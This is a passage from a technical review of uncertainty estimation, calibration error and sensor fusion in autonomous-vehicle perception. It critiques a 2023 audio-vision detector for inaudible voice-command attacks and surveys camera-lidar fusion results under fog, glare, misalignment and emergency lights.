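Engineers use selective prediction to test whether uncertainty tends to be higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones, which a proper score alone does not show. The system withholds its least certain outputs, and engineers plot the error rate among the outputs it keeps (the risk) against the share it keeps (the coverage). In the ECE example above, 18 of the 100 detections were wrong, so the risk is 18% at full coverage. Withholding the 20 less confident detections leaves 8 errors in 80, a risk of 10% at 80% coverage. If the confidences were unrelated to the errors, the risk would stay near 18% however many detections the system withheld.

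*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* describes a program that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on, and marks the pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the highest that keeps errors on the calibration images within a target. Unlike conformal risk control, this rule adds no margin for the limited number of calibration images, and the claimed control of errors holds only "up to sampling variability".

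The result also depends on which detections the test includes. In Golovchits and colleagues' study, vacuity ranked errors across all drone detections at 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Most of those errors had low detection scores and were easy to pick out. Among confident detections, the ones a car would act on, the figure fell to 0.82, below the 0.87 for the ordinary detection score.

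Temperature scaling does not change a risk-coverage curve for detections, because the curve depends only on their ranking. A detector's confidences can be well calibrated but fail to distinguish its errors from its correct detections, or they can rank detections well but be badly calibrated. Like D-ECE, the curve leaves out every object the detector missed, because a system can withhold only what it has detected.

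## What did the 2023 audio-vision study show?

In *Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Guan, Pan and colleagues (2023) built an audio-vision detector to protect a car's voice assistant. The detector takes a spoken command and a view of the road, and classifies the command as safe or unsafe to carry out. The researchers measured its expected calibration error (ECE), ran it with Monte Carlo dropout, and concluded that measuring uncertainty helps to make multimodal models robust and is a step towards interpretability. Their experiments support a much weaker conclusion, partly because of how they assembled the test data.

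### Commands the driver cannot hear

The threat is a command that the driver cannot hear but the car's voice assistant can. The assistant then acts as though the driver had spoken. Other researchers had already demonstrated the problem on phones and, according to *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guan, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), on Audi cars. The harm it could do depends on what the assistant controls. The 2021 paper describes drivers using voice systems for directions, emails, phone calls and music, and discusses future cars that would also take driving commands by voice. Both papers focus mainly on Level 5 cars, so they use the term "driver assistance" for vehicles that would need no driver.

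The study's defence rejects a command that does not fit the camera view. "Stop" makes little sense in fast-moving motorway traffic, so the car should ignore it, regardless of how the sound reached the microphone.

In the 2021 version, each example combined a picture of a German traffic sign with one of four spoken words: "go", "left", "right" or "stop". A mismatched pair, such as the word "stop" with a right-turn sign, represented an attack. The best of six networks reached 99% accuracy on ordinary pairs and 89.2% on mismatched ones. These figures are somewhat inflated because Guan and colleagues tested each network after every pass through the training data and reported its best result. They worried that a misread image would cause false alarms, which could become a problem for drivers if frequent, and they planned to add more cameras.

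### Four thousand pairs

For the 2023 study, Guan and colleagues could find no dataset that combined driving scenes with suitable spoken commands, so they assembled one from two existing collections. The images come from a dataset that Audi released for research. Geyer, Kassahun and colleagues (2020), in *A2D2*, describe it as daytime recordings from highways, country roads and cities in southern Germany. The words "go" and "stop" come from Google Speech Commands, a collection of one-second clips recorded by volunteers. Each of the 4,000 "pairs" is really three items, namely a spoken word and the matching images from the front-left and front-right cameras. People helped to select the images, and the car's recorded speed determined which scenario an image belonged to:

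| Command | Speed in the images | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 km/h | Cannot go | Unsafe |
| Go | 5–10 km/h | Can go | Safe |
| Stop | 15–20 km/h | Can stop | Safe |
| Stop | 25 km/h or more | Cannot stop | Unsafe |

Speed is presumably a proxy for what the car could safely do. A stationary car probably had a red light or another vehicle in front of it, while a car creeping forward had room to move. But the scheme has no examples labelled safe in which the driver says "go" from a standstill, which is when a driver would most naturally say it. It also omits speeds between the bands, such as 22 km/h, where the right label is least obvious.

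The detector processes images with VGG16, a network designed for photographs, and sound with VGGish, a similar network for audio. It has an early-fusion version and a late-fusion version, which merges one score for the sound with one score for both images. Guan and colleagues tried each version with two kinds of sound input, the Mel-spectrogram described earlier and Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarize the overall shape of the spectrogram at each moment in a short list of numbers.

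### One pair between the two best results

The four variants performed as follows:

| Fusion | Sound input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Mel-spectrogram | 92.25% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 6.21 |
| Early | MFCC | 91.50% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 5.71 |
| Late | Mel-spectrogram | 90.00% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 6.97 |
| Late | MFCC | 92.00% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 3.01 |

Guan and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. With 4,000 pairs, each part would hold 400. All four accuracies are multiples of 0.25%, or one pair in 400. An average over ten parts could be any multiple of 0.025%, so four such averages would all be multiples of 0.25% by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The published figures therefore seem to come from a single test set of 400 pairs, though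 the paper does not confirm this.

With 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 92.25% is:

1.96 × √(0.9225 × 0.0775 / 400) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

The two best variants, at 92.25% and 92.00%, differ by one pair, and the worst, at 90.00%, is only nine pairs behind the best. These results are too close to show that either type of fusion, or either sound input, is more accurate.

The margin accounts only for chance in which pairs ended up in the test set, not for overlap between training and test data, which could have raised all four results. A2D2 includes long continuous recordings, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Listening to the World Improves Speech Command Recognition* (2017) reports that most speakers in Google Speech Commands said each command word five times. Guan and colleagues do not say how they divided the pairs. If they did so at random, the detector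 may have been trained on the same street corners and voices that appeared in the test.

### Did the detector need the sound?

A more basic problem is that each speed band in the table of scenarios occurs with only one command. Images taken at a standstill or at 25 km/h or more are always labelled "unsafe", and images taken at 5–10 or 15–20 km/h are always labelled "safe". A network that ignored the spoken command and learned to recognise the four kinds of scene could, in principle, label every pair correctly.

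The late-fusion results suggest that something like this happened. Suppose each scene had appeared with both words, so that a scene safe for "go" was unsafe for "stop" and the reverse. Neither the sound classifier nor the image classifier could then do better than guessing on its own, since each word and each scene would be safe half the time. Adding their separate scores could be right for at most three of the four combinations of word and scene, or 75% of a balanced test. Late fusion reached 90% and 92%. If it merged separate scores as the paper describes, most of that accuracy must have come from the images.

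The sound may still have helped, because the word "go" leaves only two speed bands to tell apart. A test with images alone would have shown how much it helped, but Guan and colleagues report no such test. They also argue that two cameras are better than one without reporting a result for one camera. The simplest fix would be to pair every scene with both words and label each combination. The 2021 study came closer to this, since its mismatched pairs were random combinations of signs and words. Although that study was artificial, it is better evidence that a network can compare a command with a picture.

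A2D2 includes the car's own speed measurements. If the labels follow the published speed bands, a speech recogniser and a few lines of code reading the speedometer would reproduce them almost perfectly. The network instead had to estimate the speed band from clues in two still images, such as blur or the type of road.

### How much calibration error is due to chance?

ECE is subject to chance in a way that accuracy is not. A perfectly calibrated model has a true calibration error of zero, but its measured ECE is almost always above zero, because the accuracy in each bin differs a little from the confidence by luck. ECE adds up the sizes of these differences, so lucky and unlucky bins do not cancel. If bin b holds n_b of the N outputs and their true accuracy is p_b, the expected result for a perfectly calibrated model is roughly:

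chance ECE ≈ Σ (n_b / N) × 0.8 × √(p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b)

The square root is the standard error of the bin's accuracy, and 0.8 converts it to an average absolute difference.

Guan and colleagues do not give the number of outputs in each bin, but they say most had a confidence above 0.9. Suppose that 320 of the 400 outputs fall in the top bin and are 97% accurate, and the other 80 are spread over five bins of 16 with an accuracy of 70%. Overall accuracy is then 91.6%, close to the published figures. The top bin contributes about 0.6 points and the five small bins about 1.8, so a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 2.4 points from sampling error alone. With four bins of 20 instead, the ECE would be 2.2 points. Repeated tests would vary around these values but seldom exceed 4 points.

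Simulations show the same effect. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) drew a million samples of 200 outputs each from a perfectly calibrated model, and the standard ECE systematically indicated large calibration errors. They found that the bias was worst when calibration was perfect. The bias also led to bad choices among three methods of recalibrating a network. They picked the best method in only three of ten cases when they used the standard ECE, but in seven when they used a less biased version.

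By this standard, the ECE of 3.01 for late fusion with MFCCs is about what a perfectly calibrated model would produce. The other three values, between 5.71 and 6.97, are too high to be due to chance alone and probably reflect real miscalibration. Guan and colleagues report that early fusion's average confidence was considerably higher than its accuracy, a form of overconfidence common in modern networks.

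They also describe late fusion as well calibrated and early fusion as untrustworthy. That is true only of the MFCC variant. With the Mel-spectrogram, late fusion had the worst ECE of the four. Even the comparison between the two MFCC variants is uncertain. For an overconfident model, ECE is roughly the average confidence minus the accuracy, so the 2.6-point margin on accuracy carries over to ECE, and the gap between 5.71 and 3.01 is about the same size. However, *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) shows that chance inflates the ECE of a well-calibrated model more than that of a badly calibrated one, so late fusion's true advantage may be larger than the measured one.

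More test data would have helped, and the researchers probably had it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a squared version of ECE and finds that it shrinks in proportion to the number of test cases. The bias of ordinary ECE shrinks with the square root of that number. Pooling the predictions from all ten parts of the data would have given 4,000 test cases, reduced the chance ECE from 2.4 to about 0.8 points and cut the margin on accuracy to about the same size. Another option is a newer estimator, such as the one in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which fits a correction to the model's confidences on one part of the data and measures how much it improves predictions on the rest. Because chance patterns in the first part do not recur in the second, the estimate is on average no higher than the true error.

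### What the dropout runs measured

Guan and colleagues also ran the test set through the detector 100 times with dropout switched on. Single passes of the early-fusion model averaged 91.55% accuracy, and combining the passes gave 92.25%. For late fusion, the average was 91.49% and the combined result was 93.75%. Combining passes therefore classified about three more pairs in 400 correctly for early fusion and nine more for late fusion. These improvements are plausible because averaging several predictions often raises accuracy a little, but they are small enough that chance may explain part of them.

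The paper presents the spread of the 100 accuracies as an uncertainty interval for the model. The spread measures how much the score on the whole test set changes when different units are switched off, not how uncertain the detector's output is for a particular command. To assess uncertainty for individual commands, the researchers would have had to compare the 100 predictions for each pair and check whether they disagreed more often on the pairs the detector got wrong. They report no such comparison.

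Monte Carlo dropout is also "only suitable for testing in the development phase", according to the study, because of the computing it requires. So even if the runs had produced useful estimates for single commands, the car would not have had those estimates while driving.

### Robustness and interpretability

The paper's claim about robustness would need a test under worsening conditions, which the study does not include. The audio consists of ordinary recordings of people saying "go" and "stop", with no inaudible commands. A2D2 includes rainy weather, but Guan and colleagues give no separate results for it. They did not block a camera, add noise to the microphone or test on roads from another dataset. They acknowledge that live sensor data would differ from their training data and reduce accuracy, but they do not estimate by how much.

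The detector also did not use uncertainty in its decisions. It accepted or rejected a command according to the predicted class, regardless of confidence. Guan and colleagues suggest that a future version could apply a threshold so that the system acts only on sufficiently reliable predictions. They also write that uncertainty can guide adjustments to training, but they measured it only in four finished models and did not test this by training one model with such adjustments and another without them.

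One of the study's conclusions is that models must trade accuracy against robustness. If ECE is the measure of reliability, as in most of the paper, the results do not show this trade-off. Late fusion with the Mel-spectrogram had the lowest accuracy and the worst ECE. Late fusion with MFCCs had the best ECE and classified only one fewer pair correctly than the most accurate model.

The case for interpretability rests on the ECE values and on charts comparing confidence with accuracy. A developer who knows from these that the early-fusion model is overconfident can discount its 95% outputs. But the same discount applies to every command, so it doesn't help the developer understand why the detector rejected one "stop" and accepted another, or what kind of road might confuse it. The charts also could not have revealed that the images alone nearly determined the labels, because a model can be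 well calibrated on such data while ignoring the driver's words.

### The approach in a car

The paper's main practical argument is that a detector that checks what a command means, not how it sounds, needs no recordings of inaudible attacks. This is a good argument because such recordings are hard to collect, and an earlier classifier mentioned in the 2021 paper had only 24 for training and testing together. The detector should also work against kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet, provided the command conflicts with the scene. Guan and colleagues add that the late-fusion model has far fewer parameters than the early-fusion one at similar accuracy, which would suit a car's limited computer.

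The 2023 paper lists several drawbacks. The detector does not use the car's route or its distance from other objects. Bad weather can blur the images. The training data depend on human judgement about which commands suit which scenes, and cover only a limited range of camera views.

The approach has another weakness that more data would not fix. A malicious command passes whenever it fits the scene, because the check has no information about who spoke. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy*, a dissertation on camera and lidar systems, shows that false data can similarly pass a consistency check if they agree with the other sensor. Many commands also have nothing to do with the road. The voice systems described in the 2021 paper sent messages and made calls, and a camera cannot help decide whether the driver asked for either.

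Rejecting genuine commands would be a more frequent problem, since almost every command a car receives comes from the people inside it. For early fusion with the Mel-spectrogram, the published precision and recall imply that the detector got about 5% of one class wrong and about 10% of the other. The paper does not report which class had which error rate, so the car would refuse either one safe command in ten or one in 20. In the second case, it would also let through one unsafe command in ten. Either refusal rate would annoy a driver who used voice commands every day. Some of the refusals would be correct by the study's labels but wrong in practice. For example, the detector learned to reject "stop" at 50 km/h, but a passenger in a driverless car might call it after noticing something the cameras missed.

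In a Level 2 car the driver can brake, so it matters less if the system wrongly refuses a spoken "stop". For the same reason, there is little need to let voice commands control such a car's movement.

### Other defences and later work

Other defences try to establish who is speaking. *SIEVE* uses sound alone to do this for speech recognition in cars. It first filters out commands that come from several of the car's loudspeakers at once, then checks whether a single source is a person or a loudspeaker, and finally uses the direction of the voice to tell the driver from the passengers. It could therefore reject a false command that fits the traffic, which the camera check would accept. *Sok* (2024), an overview of security in voice-controlled systems, describes another defence, in which the system sets the user a challenge and carries out the command only if the right response arrives in time.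 This stops some attacks but makes voice control less convenient by adding a step to every command.

These methods could complement a camera check, because an attacker would have to both imitate the driver and choose a command that suits the road. The 2023 study did not compare its detector with any of these methods, so it is unknown how much the cameras would add.

Later researchers do not seem to have adopted the detector. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites the study, but its defence works on the sound reaching the microphone and uses no camera. It blocked more than 98% of attacks in tests on smartphones, not in cars. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2023 experiments or tested the detector with real inaudible commands in a moving vehicle.

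## Does uncertainty make a multimodal detector more robust?

Fusion can make a detector more robust by giving a sensor less weight when its output is unreliable, and an uncertainty estimate is one way to set that weight. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on cameras and lidar. Several of their detectors are more robust to fog, glare or misaligned sensors. But most of these experiments also changed the network or its training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the uncertainty estimates.

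### A siren and an empty view

Suppose an emergency vehicle is nearby 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. The microphone picks up a sound that is 50 times likelier if a vehicle with a siren is nearby than if none is. The camera shows no emergency vehicle, and an empty view is only 0.2 times as likely if there is one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by both factors:

1/99 × 50 × 0.2 ≈ 0.10

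Odds of 0.10 correspond to a probability of 9%. If the system detects that low sun has blinded the camera, the camera's factor becomes 1, because the view would look empty whether or not an ambulance was coming. The odds then rise to 0.51 and the probability to 34%. A car that alerts its driver at 25% would do so only in the second case.

Partial knowledge gives an intermediate result. If there is an even chance that the camera is blinded, and a working camera almost never reports an ambulance on an empty road, the factor is 0.6 and the probability is 23%. Underestimating the chance of blindness can let a blinded camera suppress a correct alert, while overestimating it can make the system ignore good evidence that the road is empty and raise more false alarms.

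Multiplying the factors assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an emergency vehicle is nearby, the sound gives no further information about what the camera will show. Heavy rain breaks this assumption because it can impair both sensors at once. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to an earlier detector that merged confidence scores by Bayes' rule. A trained fusion network can learn how the sensors' errors are related, but only for conditions in its training data.

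Most object detectors attach uncertainty to the boxes they draw, but they may draw no boxes when the camera is blinded, which gives the same output as an empty road. To choose between a factor of 0.2 and a factor of 1, the system needs an estimate of how well the camera is working overall. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a camera-lidar detector with such an estimate. The detector combines a reliability score for the whole scene with evidence about each object, then relies on the camera, the lidar or both.

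### Noise in training, not in the car

Two sensors can give different positions for the same object even when both work well. At 50 km/h a car travels 28 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so a lidar scan and a camera image taken 20 milliseconds apart show the same parked van in slightly different places. In *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested a detector against this kind of misalignment at Bosch, a car-parts supplier.

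In Feng and colleagues' detector, a lidar network proposes boxes and predicts a variance for each coordinate. A smaller network then refines the boxes using features from both sensors. While training the smaller network, they shifted each proposed box by random amounts drawn from a distribution with the predicted variances. The smaller network thus learned to correct errors in the boxes, which tended to be larger where the lidar network was less certain.

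The detector was trained on undisturbed data from KITTI, a collection of sunny daytime drives around Karlsruhe, and tested on frames whose lidar points had been shifted by a random distance. It was scored by average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. For the same shift, the detector scored up to nearly 20 points higher than one trained without the random movements.

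That is a large gain, but the random movements are used only in training. In the car, the detector does not use the variances to give either sensor less weight. The experiment therefore shows that predicted uncertainty can generate useful training data, which differs from the claim in the siren example.

Fixed noise can also improve detection. On undisturbed data, moving the boxes randomly with a fixed standard deviation of 10 centimetres gave an AP of 63.2, against 62.0 with the predicted variances and 61.4 with no movement. At 30 centimetres the AP fell to 59.0, which was worse than using the lidar alone. With the predicted variances, the engineers didn't have to find the right amount of noise by trial and error, and the detector did better than with fixed noise when the sensors were misaligned.

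Predicting a variance improved the lidar network even without the random movements, because it changed the training loss. On Bosch's own recordings, AP for cars 50 to 70 metres away rose from 38.4 to 42.2, and the movements added only another 0.6. A detector that outputs uncertainty may therefore be more accurate than its predecessor even if the car never uses that output.

### Fog, snow and a blinded camera

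Lou and colleagues used uncertainty while the detector was running. They ran the last layers of a camera network and a lidar network ten times per frame with dropout on to estimate the uncertainty of each box's class and position. A small network for each sensor processed these uncertainties and the box's confidence. A gating network then compared the two sensors and gave each box a new confidence, and an existing fusion network called CLOCs merged the boxes.

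The gating network is needed partly because the two sensors' uncertainties are on different scales, since the camera predicts 2D boxes in pixels and the lidar predicts 3D boxes in metres. The uncertainties also respond differently to the weather. In dense fog, position uncertainty rose sharply for the camera's false detections but fell slightly for the lidar's. A rule that favoured the sensor with the lower uncertainty would often choose the wrong one.

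The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty, with either of two lidar networks, SECOND or PointPillars. The upper three rows use KITTI and the lower three use STF, a dataset that includes drives in bad weather.

| Condition | SECOND, ordinary fusion | SECOND, with uncertainty | PointPillars, ordinary fusion | PointPillars, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (KITTI) | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
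| Simulated attack on camera | 77.7 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Simulated glare on camera | 78.3 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Clear (STF) | 48.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| Dense fog | 31.9 | 35.5 | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| Snow | 41.1 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 40.3 |

The detector with uncertainty did better in fog and glare with both lidar networks. In snow and under attack, the gain depended on the lidar network. The fog figures come from only 88 scenes. Lou and colleagues repeated the test ten times with SECOND and found a consistent improvement, but they used the same scenes each time, so the repeats cannot show how the result would vary in other fog.

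When the gating structure was removed and the uncertainties were fed straight into CLOCs, the detector's AP in fog was still 35.4. That is nearly the full improvement, so the gating structure can explain little of the gain in fog. Under attack, the same arrangement scored 75.6, about two points below ordinary fusion without uncertainty, so unprocessed uncertainty can evidently make detection worse.

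Lou and colleagues did not test the gating structure with confidence scores alone, so it is unclear what uncertainty adds to it. They also retrained both sensor networks with dropout and a variance loss, and a similar change alone improved Bosch's detector. Finally, they set a looser limit on overlapping boxes, which left CLOCs with more candidates. The fog result is encouraging, but the gating structure, the retraining and the looser limit could each account for part of it.

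Running the networks repeatedly slowed detection. The camera network went from 40 frames per second to about 6, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.3 metres between frames instead of 35 centimetres. Lou and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after five runs, so stopping there would recover some of the speed.

Sensor fusion provides some robustness even without uncertainty estimates. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested a widely used camera-lidar detector that has no uncertainty weighting. The detector still performed well when the camera was obstructed and the lidar was clear, but its performance dropped significantly without lidar. A test of whether uncertainty improves robustness therefore needs a baseline that fuses the same sensors without uncertainty estimates, because a comparison with a single-sensor detector would also include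 the benefit of the second sensor.

Training on damaged inputs can also raise robustness. In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) degrade camera images in various ways and measure how much the network's features change. Their detector learns from these changes to predict which parts of an image are unreliable, and it limits the influence of those parts on the fused result. This is close to the mechanism in the siren example. But the detector was also trained on many kinds of damage, and ordinary fusion might improve with the same training.

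### Two simulated detectors

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of uncertainty is to leave out real detectors altogether. Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm*, took the true positions of objects from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and added random errors to imitate two detectors. They merged the results with a Kalman filter, which tracks each object over time and gives more weight to measurements with a smaller variance. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same position, the weighting is:

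x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

| Simulated detectors | Position error, better detector alone | Position error, fused |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 0.72 m | 0.51 m |
| Both inaccurate | 1.73 m | 1.29 m |
| One of each | 0.72 m | 0.67 m |

When both detectors are accurate, knowing the uncertainty makes little difference. Averaging two estimates with independent errors of equal size divides the error by √2, and 0.72/√2 is 0.51, the same as the filter's result.

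The uncertainty matters when one detector is much worse than the other. With typical errors of 0.72 and 1.73 metres, a plain average would have an error of about:

½ × √(0.72² + 1.73²) ≈ 0.94 m

That is worse than the good detector alone. Weighting by variance should instead give:

1 / √(1/0.72² + 1/1.73²) ≈ 0.66 m

The filter's measured error of 0.67 metres is almost the same. So in this case, correct uncertainty estimates make fusion slightly helpful instead of harmful, mainly by limiting the damage from the worse detector.

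This is a best case, because Fadili and colleagues gave the filter the true size of the errors they had added. A real detector has to estimate it, and one that wrongly gave both sensors the same variance would be back at 0.94 metres. The simulated errors were also independent and centred on the true position, so the test did not cover a badly mounted sensor, which would be wrong in the same direction every time.

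The filter outperformed older methods partly because it matched the right boxes to each other. One older method had an average error of 1.33 metres when unmatched boxes counted as errors, but 0.88 metres under the conventional measure, which ignores them. Another method that used the same matching as the filter, with simpler weighting, also reached 0.67 metres. The filter did less well on direction. When it combined a good detector with a poor one, its average error was 4.4 degrees, compared with 3.1 for the good detector alone. Correct weighting should not increase the average error, so the filter apparently gave the poor detector too much influence.

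### Disagreement can lower the reported uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Fusion for Multi-Modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds on the evidential outputs described earlier, with vacuity, u, as the measure of uncertainty. Each class also gets a belief, e_k/S, and for each sensor the beliefs and u add up to 1. The detector then merges the two sensors with Dempster's rule, a formula for combining evidence from separate sources. The fused uncertainty is:

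u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

C is the conflict, found by multiplying each belief from one sensor by the other sensor's beliefs in different classes and adding up the products. In the paper's worked example, the lidar's uncertainty is 0.18 and the camera's is 0.12. The two sensors agree almost completely, and the fused uncertainty is 0.02.

In the study's main result about uncertainty, fusion lowered it by 77% for cars, 78% for pedestrians and 69% for cyclists, compared with one of the two lidar networks tested. But the formula guarantees some reduction. Since C can never exceed (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂), the fused uncertainty can never exceed that of either sensor, however strongly they disagree.

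Suppose the camera output has a belief of 0.9 in "pedestrian", the lidar output has a belief of 0.9 in "cyclist", and each has an uncertainty of 0.1. The conflict is 0.81, so the fused uncertainty is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05, which is about half of each sensor's uncertainty even though the two sensors disagree. The fused beliefs, at 0.47 for each class, show the disagreement, but a car that checked only the uncertainty would miss it. The paper treats high uncertainty as a sign of conflict between sensors and calls its scores calibrated, but it does not compare them with how often the detector was wrong.

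The accuracy results have a similar weakness, because the baseline uses lidar alone. With the newer of the two lidar networks, fusion raised average 3D AP from 36.9 to 46.8. A version that merged the sensors' confidence scores but left out the evidential class fusion reached 44.8, so the evidential part added two points. It added eight with the older lidar network. Neither gain necessarily comes from uncertainty, since the evidential part also brings in the camera's information about each object's class.

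If the camera has no matching box, the system sets the camera's evidence to zero. The camera's uncertainty is then 1, and Dempster's rule returns the lidar's class beliefs unchanged, much like the factor of 1 for the blinded camera. However, a camera with a clear view of an empty road also has no matching box, so the system cannot distinguish it from a camera that is unable to see. The paper states that a completely blocked camera and a failed lidar were not fully explored.

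### Does calibration survive a change in conditions?

The siren example also relies on a camera factor of 0.2, which an engineer would have to estimate from recordings. If most of the recordings were made on clear days, the factor may be wrong in fog. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or calibrated on and the conditions it is used in.

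In 2019, Ovadia and others compared uncertainty methods for classifiers on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. Calibration generally worsened as the difference grew. Temperature scaling worked well on data similar to the training data but lost much of its benefit on shifted data, where deep ensembles tended to perform best.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to 3D object detectors, testing a six-camera detector and a lidar detector separately. Ensembles did poorly, even on familiar data. An ensemble of six camera networks had an AP of 33.2, against 38.3 for a single network, and its calibration was slightly worse. This is probably because it is hard to tell which boxes from different networks belong to the same object in crowded street scenes.

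An ordinary correction such as Platt scaling adjusts a detector's confidence the same way in a snowstorm as on a clear day. Beemelmanns and colleagues try to make the correction depend on how familiar the detection is. Their detectors represent each possible object as a list of 256 numbers. After training, a separate model learns which lists are common among correctly detected objects. It then gives each new detection a density, which is higher when its list resembles those from training.

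The density then adjusts the correction. For temperature scaling, the formula is:

T(d) = T × (1 + γ tanh(s·d))

Here d is how far the detection's density lies from the average in the calibration data, s is a fitted constant, and γ limits the size of the adjustment. For class confidence, γ is set to 0.2, so the temperature can change by at most 20%. With T = 1, a detection with a raw confidence of 95% can fall no lower than 92%. The limit prevents extreme corrections, but it also leaves badly overconfident outputs overconfident.

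They fitted both corrections separately for each class on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest. For distribution shift, they used simulated snow, fog, blur, darkness and other faults at three levels of severity. The table gives the D-ECE, averaged over object classes and a range of confidence thresholds.

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, shifted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, shifted |
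|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Platt scaling | 4.0% | 8.0% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Density-aware Platt scaling | 3.9% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 6.8% |

Shift doubled the error of ordinary Platt scaling for the camera and tripled it for the lidar. Even so, Platt scaling fitted to each class cut the lidar error under shift from 22.5% to 7.0%. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the standard corrections under shift as close to no correction at all, which is too harsh on these per-class versions. A single correction for all classes reduced the lidar error only to 15.8%, so fitting each class separately mattered far more than adding density.

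Using density in the correction removed only about a twentieth of the error that shift had added. For the camera, all of that improvement came from darkness, where the error fell from 8.9% to 7.0%. In snow, fog, blur and excessive brightness, density-aware Platt scaling was slightly worse than ordinary Platt scaling. Density helped more with a more flexible correction fitted in Boston and tested in Singapore, where it cut the error from 5.1% to 3.6%. This is a more natural test than simulated weather, although it covers only one pair of cities.

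The method helped more with the lidar's position estimates, as measured by the average gap between how often the true position falls within the predicted margins and how often it should. Under shift, density-aware scaling reduced this gap from 5.3% to 4.0%, compared with about 1.5% in normal conditions. But when the lidar was misaligned, the gap was 8.2% with no correction, 7.6% with ordinary scaling and 8.9% with density-aware scaling. A plausible explanation is that a displaced scan still looks like a normal street, so the detections seem familiar even though every box is in the wrong place.

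The density model took nine milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, more than a quarter of the time available at 30 frames per second. A simpler one took 0.6 milliseconds and was nearly as good.

None of these corrections helped the detectors find more objects, and AP barely changed. Better calibration ought to give fusion better weights, but Beemelmanns and colleagues did not fuse the camera and lidar, so their experiment does not show that a fused detector would miss fewer objects in fog.

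### Flashing emergency lights

The object being detected can itself make a detector's confidence unstable. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car fitted with red and blue emergency lights, then ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. Confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors they name. One detector gave the same car a confidence of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

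Confidence rose and fell as the lights flashed. In recordings of a blue light, it did so about 1.3 times per second, the same flash rate that a light sensor measured in the laboratory. The swings were larger in the dark. One detector's confidence never fell below 0.95 in full daylight but dropped to 0.59 in complete darkness. The effect also depended on the type of light. With red and blue lights, the same detector's confidence was below 0.4 in a fifth of frames, whereas a blue light on its own had little effect until the confidence threshold reached 0.9.

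Feldman and colleagues tested three object trackers, which link detections from one frame to the next, but none compensated for detections lost for less than a second. They had more success combining a network that removes the glare with a detector retrained on images with artificial emergency lights. For two of the detectors, this raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest confidence values by 0.33.

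In a fusion system, a camera confidence of 0.03 could mean that there is probably no car, or that glare has made the image hard to interpret. If the system always treats a low score as a sign of absence, it will count the camera as evidence against an ambulance directly ahead. An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it can distinguish these cases. The even-chance calculation in the siren example also assumed that whether the camera is blinded is unrelated to whether an emergency vehicle is present. Here the vehicle blinds the camera, so a rhythmic drop in confidence is in principle evidence that one is there.

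The researchers had no access to the detectors inside the cars and caution that those detectors may behave differently. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances.

### Attacks on more than one sensor

An attacker can try to produce errors that look reliable. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles. Most studies covered a single sensor, and only a few examined fusion. Khan et al. also simulated a coordinated attack on two types of sensor, which produced a false object with high confidence. When both sensors give the same false result, weighting them by uncertainty offers no protection, because neither appears unreliable.

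Uncertainty weighting also gives attackers a new target. If they can make a working sensor's output look uncertain, the system will discount good evidence, and they don't need to create a convincing false object. The attack in Lou and colleagues' experiment altered only the camera images and was designed to disrupt detections, not to manipulate the uncertainty estimates. The small gains in that test may therefore overstate the protection against an attacker who knows how the fusion works.

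### How much of the evidence concerns sound?

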